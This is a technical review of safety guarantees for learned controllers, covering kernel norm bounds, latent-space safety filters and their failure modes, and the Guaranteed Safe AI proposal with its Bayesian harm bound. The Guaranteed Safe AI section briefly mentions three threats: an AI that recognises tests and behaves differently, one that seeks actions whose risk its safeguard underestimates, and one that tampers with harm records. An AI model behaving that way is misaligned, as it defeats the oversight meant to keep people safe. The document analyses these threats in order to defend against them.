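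On test functions with known norms, both algorithms were very accurate. For sin 2π*x* under the middle of the three kernels, the true norm was 21.192, the estimate was 21.190 and the estimated upper bound was 21.288. Under the least smooth kernel, the second algorithm gave an upper bound of 4.49873 for the same function, just below the true norm of 4.49880, although Wenzel and colleagues state that it always gave a true upper bound. An error that small would rarely matter, but it shows that the output is an estimate. They describe the algorithms as heuristic to some extent, because the theorems concern ever finer grids and a computer has to stop at a finite grid.

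However, the method used up to 513 exact values for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two, so it is limited to problems with few dimensions. The function must be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the theory does not cover the squared exponential kernel. Above all, the engineer must be able to evaluate *f* everywhere, safely and without noise.

These conditions can hold when the "unknown" function is a computation. In their control example, an optimization program calculates the correct command for a chemical reactor, but solving it at every step can take too long, so engineers want to replace it with a fast approximation and bound the error. The researchers estimated the norm of the program's output as 46, fitted an approximation to 50 samples and found no violation of the resulting bound on a grid of 10,000 points. A machine that has to learn by trial and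 error is a different case, because engineers who could safely test every setting on a fine grid would not need a safe learning algorithm.

### The case for stated assumptions

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point, and itself assumes a known *B*. When an assumption is written down, engineers know what to check and can make it more conservative. A constant *β* = 2 offers neither advantage, because it doesn't correspond to any stated claim about the machine.

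Conservatism also sacrifices less performance as the mathematics improves. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) derives much tighter bounds for noise that cannot exceed a fixed size. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared several valid bounds in a simulated control task and found that the choice affected how often a safe controller succeeded. The bound with the lowest success rate came from the same 2013 thesis as the formula for *β* above. Better formulas could therefore allow some of the SafeOpt runs that never got started to begin.

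This reply is right that assumptions are needed, but it does not answer the specific objection to *B*. Reed and his co-authors write that an earlier technique can formally bound the norm. Any such technique needs more information than the data and limits on the function's size and slope, because a tiny ripple in the function can make the norm enormous while barely affecting them. Recent work generally acknowledges the gap. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which speeds up the calculations for safe control, calls obtaining *B* a well-known problem. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about noise but still assumes a known norm.

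*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller with a safety filter that accepts a command only if it is safe for every plant within the error bound. When the uncertainty is so large that no command passes, the controller applies the command with the most favourable possible effect on safety, measures the result and updates the model, whereas many other methods switch to a backup controller. The paper proves that with high probability the system stays safe if the controller samples fast enough, even without a backup controller or a prior model. This guarantee depends on the premise that *B* is a "known positive scalar".

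In a simulated cruise control task, the filter had no acceptable command at many moments in the first six seconds, but the car kept a safe distance throughout. A simulated quadrotor also stayed safe. In both simulations, the controller took a measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second during exploration. At lower measurement rates, some runs failed, but fewer than when the exploratory commands were random.

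Capone and colleagues note that the premise about the norm depends on choosing the right kernel. In the simulations they fitted the kernel's settings to 10 data points, too few to learn much about fast variation in the plant. Choosing a high *B* to be cautious also requires more data, because it raises *β*, and the number of measurements that the theorem requires grows at least as the square of *β*. Doubling *β* therefore means sampling at least four times as fast. If *B* is too low, the theorem no longer applies, and the filter may accept a command that takes the system out of the safe region.

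## Safety filters built on neural world models

A simulated cruise control needs only a few numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. A robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them must work from camera images instead, and nobody can write down an equation for when the sweets will fall out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for such tasks by learning almost every part of it from data.

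A latent safety filter checks each action a robot proposes before the robot carries it out. An encoder, a neural network, compresses the current images into a latent state, typically hundreds of numbers with no assigned meaning. The robot's task policy (the rule that normally chooses its actions) proposes an action, and a world model predicts the latent state that would follow. A value function then scores how far this predicted state is from one where failure is unavoidable. If the score is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action from a safety policy, which chooses actions only to keep the score high.

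### What exact reachability guarantees

The score comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for systems with known equations. An engineer first defines a margin *ℓ*(*s*), which is negative when the state *s* is a failure. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the system takes action *a*, the value function is

*V*(*s*) = min{*ℓ*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}.

*V* is the smallest margin that the system will ever reach if it chooses the best action at every step from now on.

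For example, suppose a cart is rolling toward the edge of a table, and a controller can change its speed by at most 1 centimetre per step at each step. The margin is the distance to the edge. At a speed of 4, braking as hard as possible slows the cart to 3, 2, 1 and then 0, so it travels another 6 centimetres. If the edge is 5 centimetres away, the margin is 5 but the value is −1, and the cart will go over whatever the controller does. If the edge is 7 centimetres away, the value is 1. The filter would let the cart brake, but it would block an action that keeps the speed at 4, because the next state would have a value of −3.

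If the state, the equations, the margin and *V* are all exact, every state with a value of at least zero has an action that leads to another such state. The filter can therefore keep the system out of failure forever, whatever the task policy proposes.

Engineers usually compute *V* on a grid, which is practical only for a handful of variables. One of Nakamura and colleagues' latent states has 544 numbers, and a grid with just two values for each would have more than 10¹⁶³ points. They used reinforcement learning instead, training the value function on futures that the world model predicts. To make the learning converge, they changed the equation to

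*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)*ℓ*(*s*) + *γ* min{*ℓ*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))},

where *γ* is slightly less than 1. This mixes some of the present margin into the value. In the example, the doomed cart 5 centimetres from the edge scores −0.80 if *γ* is 0.98 but +0.39 if *γ* is 0.85, so a poor choice of *γ* can make a doomed state look safe even when everything else is exact.

| Part | Exact reachability | Latent safety filter | Possible error |
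|---|---|---|---|
| State | Measured positions and speeds | An encoder's compression of images | A safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state |
| Dynamics | Known equations | A world model trained on recorded runs | The predicted next state is safer than the real one |
| Margin | A formula, such as a distance | A classifier trained on labelled images | The labels omit a kind of failure |
| Value | A solution on a grid | A network trained on predicted futures | The network inherits the errors above and adds its own |

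Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution for *V* would give an assurance only relative to the training data, and so only about the robot's "representation of the world". The filter still cut safety violations by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy acting alone. On a real arm, it corrected a human operator's motions before the sweets spilled, even with bag colours absent from the training data.

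### Familiar predictions for unfamiliar situations

When a latent world model is given a situation unlike its training data, it often wrongly predicts a familiar one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example with a simulated car that must avoid two zones. The training data had no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model had to predict a drive into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns that the drive is safe.

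Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors can begin at different stages. The encoder may replace an unfamiliar maze with one from the training data, keeping the agent and the goal in the right places but changing the walls. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong maze. Errors can also appear partway through a prediction, as when the ball in Pong returns to play after a point. The errors were most common in situations the training data covered thinly.

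The errors may also have a consistent direction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started predictions from unusual states in four simulated tasks and continued them for 50 steps. A model that worked with measured positions and speeds became unstable. The latent models drifted toward states that were common in training, while their predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. They also predicted too much reward, apparently because the robot was doing well in most of the familiar states. In a safety filter, the same drift would raise the safety scores of the actions least covered by the training data.

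### Treating uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues addressed this problem with UNISafe, a filter that counts a state as a failure if the world model's prediction of it is too uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of five or ten additional networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network starts from different random weights and outputs a prediction with a spread. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where they had plenty of training data and to differ where they had little.

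The uncertainty score *u* is the spread of the pooled predictions minus the average spread of the individual ones, where spread is measured by a form of entropy. Suppose there are two networks and the state is a single number. If both predict 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0. If one predicts 3 and the other 5, each still with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.38. If both predict 3 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 0 again, because the two predictions are identical even though each allows for a lot of randomness. The filter is meant to react to gaps in the data and ignore ordinary randomness.

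UNISafe then replaces the margin with

min{*ℓ*, *κ*(*ε* − *u*)},

where *κ* is a positive constant and *ε* is a threshold. The new margin is negative whenever *u* exceeds *ε*, so the value function learns to avoid uncertain states, as well as states from which the robot cannot avoid reaching them.

Seo and colleagues chose *ε* by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from held-out data. They took a high quantile of the uncertainty in each held-out run, then set *ε* above most of those quantiles. New runs of the same kind will therefore rarely trigger false alarms, but the method does not limit how often an unfamiliar situation receives a low uncertainty score.

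The first test of the method used a simulated car and 1,000 training runs that never entered the forbidden region. The value function correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the figure for unsafe states to 43%, so the method depends heavily on calibration.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The filters supervised the same task policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

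| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The simpler score was the variance of the ensemble's predictions, which does not separate gaps in the data from randomness. It prevented slightly more failures, but the arm often ran out of time.

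In a hardware test, a person operated a robot arm to play Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the plain filter did. These are improvements, but a 20% failure rate is far from the guarantee that exact reachability provides. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical assurance covers only the uncertainty detector, not the whole filter.

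### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can share an error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed this with a simulated car that crosses a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. None of the 1,500 runs in the training data had a patch. The ensemble's uncertainty was no higher inside the patch than outside it. The car travelled further at each step than the model predicted, the UNISafe filter did not intervene in time, and the car hit an obstacle.

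Berger and colleagues found another way for ensembles to miss errors. In their experiments, the ensemble's members disagreed strongly at first when a prediction started from an unusual state. As the prediction drifted toward familiar states, disagreement soon fell to normal levels and each step looked reliable, even though the error in the predicted path kept growing.

Hansen and Wang's results are more encouraging. They tested three uncertainty signals on 9,000 held-out sequences, and all three tracked the actual prediction error. One signal is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. Another is how much the prediction varies when the model repeats it with different random noise. Hansen and Wang conclude that these errors are mainly a problem of data coverage, while Berger and colleagues suspect a bias in the type of model they studied,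 which better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove.

The two studies used different kinds of world model, and Hansen and Wang's sequences were only 24 frames long and came from tasks in the training set. Their signals probably work for finding gaps in the data. The slippery patch is a different problem because the same actions now have different outcomes than they did in training. The old data doesn't show this change, so there is no reason for the networks' predictions to diverge.

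### Adaptive conformal inference

The residual rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch, whereas in Anderson's bursting example it stayed at zero while the estimates were wrong. UNISafe doesn't use the residual, but Cao and Bansal's filter measures it as the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the next image. The filter then scores the proposed action by the lowest value it can find inside a ball around its next prediction. When recent predictions have been accurate, the ball is small and the filter behaves much like the plain one.

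Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, sets the radius of the ball. The engineer chooses a target miss rate *α*, the fraction of residuals that may exceed the radius. The algorithm stores past residuals and keeps a working rate *αₜ*. At each step it chooses the radius so that about a fraction *αₜ* of the stored residuals are larger, and then updates the rate:

*αₜ₊₁* = *αₜ* + *λ*(*α* − *errₜ*),

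where *errₜ* is 1 if the new residual exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05, so a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a covered step raises it by 0.01. The rate holds steady when one step in five is a miss.

Suppose the algorithm has stored 100 residuals, spread evenly from 0.01 to 1, and the working rate is 0.20. The car then reaches a slippery patch where every residual is 2.

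| Step on the patch | Working rate | Radius | Does the ball cover the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.81 | No |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.86 | No |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.91 | No |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.96 | No |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.00 | Yes |

The radius hardly changes for four steps and then jumps, because the working rate is by then low enough for the large new residuals to determine the radius. If the car had three steps to avoid an obstacle, the adjustment would come too late. A larger *λ* would shorten the delay but make the radius less stable.

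The theorem behind the method states that after *T* steps, the fraction of misses differs from *α* by at most

(max{*α*, 1 − *α*} + *λ*)/(*Tλ*),

which is 17/*T* with these settings. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate must be between 18.3% and 21.7%. After 100 steps it could be as high as 37%, and for runs of 21 steps or fewer the bound rules out nothing.

The theorem holds for any sequence of residuals, even if the plant changes in the middle of a run, but it guarantees only the long-run average. A rule that used an infinite radius on four steps out of five and a radius of zero on the fifth would meet the same target. The misses can still occur at the moment of danger, and the example suggests that they often will, because residuals jump when conditions change.

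Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large ball would contain latent states that correspond to nothing physical. They derive the cap from held-out runs, so they must also assume that new runs resemble those runs. With the settings for their hardware tests, the combined theorem gives at least a 75% chance that the fraction of errors the ball misses is at most 0.45 + 17/*T*. Even when the ball covers an error, the system can be unsafe, because the value function can be wrong about the states inside the ball. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

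### Tests of the adaptive filters

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, had already applied the same update rule to a different signal. Their filter, ACoFi, scores an action, recomputes the score after the next image arrives and records any drop. Larger drops raise the score required for the task policy to continue. They call the resulting guarantee soft because it bounds only the long-run rate of errors.

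In a simulated driving task, a car using a filter with a fixed threshold spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states that counted as unsafe. With ACoFi, set to a target miss rate of 0.2, the car spent 36 steps in such states and reached about as many goals (1.20 per run, compared with 1.16). Without a filter, it reached 5.92. However, a step counted as unsafe when the learned value function gave it a negative score, so the test could not detect errors in the value function.

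On Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered, and the car crashed. The value function had learned from a world model without slippery patches, and its successive scores were wrong but consistent with one another. Cao and Bansal's own filter responded to the larger residual and steered the car away.

They then simulated an arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the best of the others. When they made the model's errors worse by changing its time step or delaying its images, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the plain filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Huriot and colleagues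 had warned of this, since UNISafe avoids unfamiliar states even when they are harmless.

In the hardware test, an arm replayed recorded attempts to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, for a total of 480 runs. When the images were up to date and the throw was ordinary, every filter rescued a good share of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many, while the other two rescued few. When the images were ten steps out of date, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many attempts as the best of the older filters.

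This is good evidence that residuals reveal errors that ensembles miss. It is limited to 20 replays for each combination of filter, condition and original outcome, and a replay doesn't show what the task policy would do after the filter returned control.

### Failures that the latent state leaves out

All these filters can react only to what the latent state contains. If the encoder discards information about an obstacle, the predicted and observed latent states both lack it, and the residual between them can stay small until the robot hits the obstacle.

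*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied hazards that an ordinary camera cannot see. In one task, a physical robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

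They then trained a third world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Using only the ordinary camera, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures. The model had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still could not infer the wax's temperature.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images showed a spill once it happened, but they weren't enough to predict one. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that spilled rice. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

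Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to make each filter intervene at a lower predicted probability of a spill. Both filters then let the full bottle spill in 14% of trials, close to the 12% target. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other by making it refuse most harmless pours.

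The refusals can be just as damaging when the hazard is visible to the camera but the encoder leaves it out of the latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block that was visible in the images. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same push safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The world model's latent state was almost identical in both scenes, and a filter that used it never distinguished them.

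They compared this filter with two others and calibrated all three to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| Source of the filter's latent state | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

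All three filters met the 2% target overall, to within sampling error, but the first accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Checking only the overall rate would have missed this failure, because most hazards involved the walls, whose positions never changed, and the filter performed well on those.

Mootz and colleagues also measured how often a filter would have to refuse safe actions to block hazards, given the latent state it uses. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to block the hazard. With the world model's latent state, 96–97% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard, compared with 44–46% for the separate encoder. The tested filters refused far fewer safe actions than these figures suggest because they could make finer distinctions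 within a cell.

A planner then steered the ball. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The world model's filter cut collisions to 4%, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals. With a filter that used the separate encoder, collisions fell to 7% and the planner still reached 72% of the goals.

A separate safety encoder is therefore promising, though the evidence comes from one maze and one world model. The 2% bound also applies only to random actions like those in the calibration data. A planner can choose actions that exploit the model's errors, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planned actions for future work.

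## Guaranteed Safe AI and the accuracy of its world model

Latent safety filters reduce a robot's failures but don't guarantee its safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that powerful AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They doubt that testing alone could justify enough confidence, because testers can miss rare failures, conditions change after deployment, and a system might recognize a test and behave differently during it.

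Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, the road and the weather, and the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to establish what the system's outputs do in the world model.

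The guarantee therefore has the same form as those in control theory:

*If the real world behaves as the world model allows, the system meets the safety specification.*

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Learned from data? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The training data contain the assumptions implicitly | No separate model |
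| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Yes |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes known scientific models seriously enough | Yes |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Possibly |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Not necessarily, though AI may help write them |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | No |

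The latent world models in robot safety filters are at level 1. Engineers can build better models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect this may not work for systems that deal directly with people, the economy or ecosystems. In those cases an algorithm has to generate the model. They suggest having language models write it as a program that people can read. Such a model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it.

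Auditors find false statements more easily than omissions. Any control engineer could have read the model in Rohrs's counterexample in seconds, and everything in it was roughly right. But it left out two fast poles, and to notice this, an auditor would have needed to know about the plant's fast behaviour from another source.

### Sound overapproximation

A model can omit details and still support a valid proof if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that every sequence of events possible in the real system is also possible in the model. If no sequence in the model leads to failure, no real one does either.

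The cart rolling toward the edge of a table could stop within 6 centimetres from a speed of 4 because each step of braking slowed it by 1. An engineer who is unsure of the brakes could use a model in which each step slows the cart by anywhere from 0.5 to 1. In the worst case the cart then needs 14 centimetres to stop, so the verifier approves only controllers that start braking at least 14 centimetres from the edge. The guarantee is valid for any brakes in that range, although the model doesn't predict where the cart will stop.

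If the table is wet and braking removes only 0.4 per step, the cart needs 18 centimetres and goes over the edge despite the proof. The engineer could avoid this by using a model that allows for complete brake failure. That model would be sound, but no moving cart would pass verification. Designers of robust controllers face the same tradeoff when they choose an error bound.

The verifier's calculations can also make a bound too loose. In the discussion under the essay *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), one participant objected that simple interval bounds become useless for large neural networks. Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, explained the cause with the function *x* − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. A simple method that treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated puts the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better methods track such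 connections but need more computation. For complex networks, Omohundro proposes having the network produce a simpler program or control policy, with a proof that it is safe, so that the network itself doesn't need to be bounded.

People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose using nondeterminism for them. The model lists what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe whichever of these the person does. If a car takes 3 seconds to stop and the model lets pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, the car must allow for anyone within 6 metres of its path. Someone running at 4 metres per second would make the model unsound. Raising the limit would fix that, but the car might then never be able to move on a crowded street.

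This approach works best when physical limits restrict what people can do. A pedestrian can only move so fast, but no comparable limit applies to how a person might respond to a chatbot's advice. A sound model of a conversation would have to include users who misunderstand the advice or act on it destructively, and few useful answers would be safe for all of them.

### The (1 − *ε*)^*n* bound

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a model that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* per step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe in the model for *n* steps, they conclude that the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

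(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If a world model has an independent probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, the probability that it makes no errors in *n* steps is (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000, this is about 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To guarantee 99% safety for that long, *ε* would have to be about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million consecutive correct predictions, or 83 hours of operation, even if the errors were independent and the conditions never changed.

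The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every model error as a safety failure. Many errors are harmless, like most of the blackouts in the Pong experiment.

The formula is also easy to misapply. It holds if the chance of an error at each step is at most *ε*, given no errors so far. An average error rate of *ε* is not enough. Suppose every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, at a random step. The error rate is one in 10,000 at every step, but no run is free of errors. The average rate alone guarantees only that a run of *n* steps is error-free with probability at least 1 − *nε*, which here is zero.

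The value of *ε* also depends on which policy produced the test data, so a model that is accurate under one policy can fail under another, even if the proof is flawless. Suppose the model is always wrong about sharp turns on wet roads and right about everything else. If the policy used in testing makes such a turn once in 10,000 steps, testers measure an *ε* of 0.0001. The verified policy might make one every 100 steps, perhaps because the model predicts that these turns are safe and quick. Under that policy *ε* is 0.01, and the guarantee for a run of 100 steps falls from 99% to 37%.

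Selection can make this worse. Suppose an AI system proposes many plans, of which 1% are safe. The verifier accepts all of the safe plans, but because of errors in the model, it also accepts 1% of the unsafe ones. About half of the accepted plans are then unsafe, even though the model is right about 99% of all plans.

For the bound to cover a new policy, *ε* must therefore be valid for every policy that the verifier might accept, or engineers must measure it again under the new policy. Even a new measurement can go out of date, because people react to the system. In discussing testing, Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate a safety record from earlier driving. The same change would invalidate an *ε* measured before it.

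*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests verifying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier. With an *ε* of 0.0001 per step, a deployment of 100 steps has a 99% guarantee. But after 100 such deployments the combined guarantee falls to 37%, unless each renewal uses new evidence about the model.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

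A system can consider many models instead of one and weight them by how well they explain the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to derive a limit on the probability of harm. It assumes that one of the models, which it calls theories, is correct, but the system doesn't know which. Following the majority could mean ignoring the correct theory, so a cautious system would act on the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible.

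Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as data arrive. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let *δ* be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every moment and for every action,

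*true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts*.

The proof depends on the fact that data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's posterior probability ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above *α*, so the system keeps the theory.

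For example, suppose that three theories remain when the system considers an action.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 0.25%. With *α* = 0.05 the system drops theory C, and the bound is 1%. With *α* = 0.0001 it keeps C, and the bound is 60%.

This method avoids one of the failures of adaptive control. In Anderson's bursting example, the controller acted on whichever pair of estimates the noise had produced. The Bayesian system would keep all the pairs that were still plausible and judge each action by the worst of them. The bound also remains valid when the system's own actions change the data it collects, so it does not require persistent excitation.

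The bound requires extreme caution. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a set threshold caused an explosion. The hidden rule was one of 1,024 equally likely vectors, so a *δ* of 1% requires an *α* below about one in 100,000. When *α* was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action. Larger values of *α* allowed more reward but also more explosions. At large values, the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, even though its estimates were high enough for most actions.

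For a theory of the real world, the required *α* could be extremely small. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The system would have to keep theories that the data had almost ruled out.

The bound also requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, with a prior above zero. For example, a valve might never fail when opened slowly and always fail when opened fast, while the system considers only two theories, that any opening has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure or a 1 in 100 chance. After 2,000 slow openings without a failure, the evidence would favor the first theory. But even the more cautious theory puts the risk of failure in a fast opening at 1%, when it is actually 100%.

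Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is not among those the system considers, and the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the system settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth. Closeness is averaged over the data, so it depends on the actions that produced the data. A theory that is very close for slow openings can therefore be useless for fast ones.

They acknowledge that the requirement is demanding and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories. They also list as an open problem the errors of the neural networks that would have to approximate these calculations, because an AI system might learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate. Measuring harm is also difficult, because the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make identical predictions until someone tampers with the records. The bound can keep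 both theories and treat the first act of tampering as harmful, but after that the data begin to count against the theory the designers intended.

### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that adding a world model doesn't solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and favours formal verification as one method among several, but he thinks its supporters claim too much. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. He says such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

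A related objection is that even perfect equations need accurate measurements. If the cart's brakes work exactly as modeled but its speed is 5 when the sensor reads 4, it needs 10 centimetres to stop instead of the 6 that the model predicts. For a human body or a society, nobody can measure more than a tiny part of the starting state.

Supporters reply that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. A DNA screening model, for instance, could reject any virus with a protein that might help it enter human cells. This would block some useful gene therapies, but the model would not have to predict the course of a disease. Dropping the need for precision does make the problem smaller, but biologists would still need a trustworthy upper limit on what each protein can do, and a harmful sequence might work in some other way.

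Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. The history of adaptive control partly supports this. Rohrs and his colleagues could identify the weak premise because the theorems stated it. But theorists had kept proving results from those premises for years after they were published, and a list of premises does not show how much damage a small violation will do. Tests on the real system also depend on assumptions, mainly that future conditions will resemble those in the tests. But they do not require anyone to have written down every important feature of the system, so they can reveal an omission that a proof cannot.

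"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate for one plan that works, whereas a guarantee needs one that is accurate, or at least cautious enough, for every plan the verifier might approve.

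The best reply to the critics is to choose narrower problems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, chips that work only in permitted locations, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. For the synthesizer, the proof could show that the machine reliably checks each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence that biologists had left off the list.

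A bet may help settle how far this works for physical devices. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the discussion under the essay, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that this would fail. He wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If someone has, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock. The person who took the other side later put their own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

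### Comparison with the adaptive control premises

Guaranteed Safe AI has weaker versions of some of the premises behind the 1980 stability theorems, and it can do without others.

| Premise of the 1980 theorems | Counterpart in Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|
| Linear plant with constant parameters | The model can be nonlinear and random, but the world must not change in ways that the model excludes |
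| Known bound on the plant's order | The model accounts for every variable that affects safety |
| Stable zeros | None, if the specification limits inputs and hidden variables as well as outputs |
| Known sign of the gain | None, if the model allows both signs |
| Known relative degree | The model allows for the real delay between actions and their effects |
| No disturbances or unmodeled dynamics | The model's allowed behaviours include the effects of every disturbance and omission |

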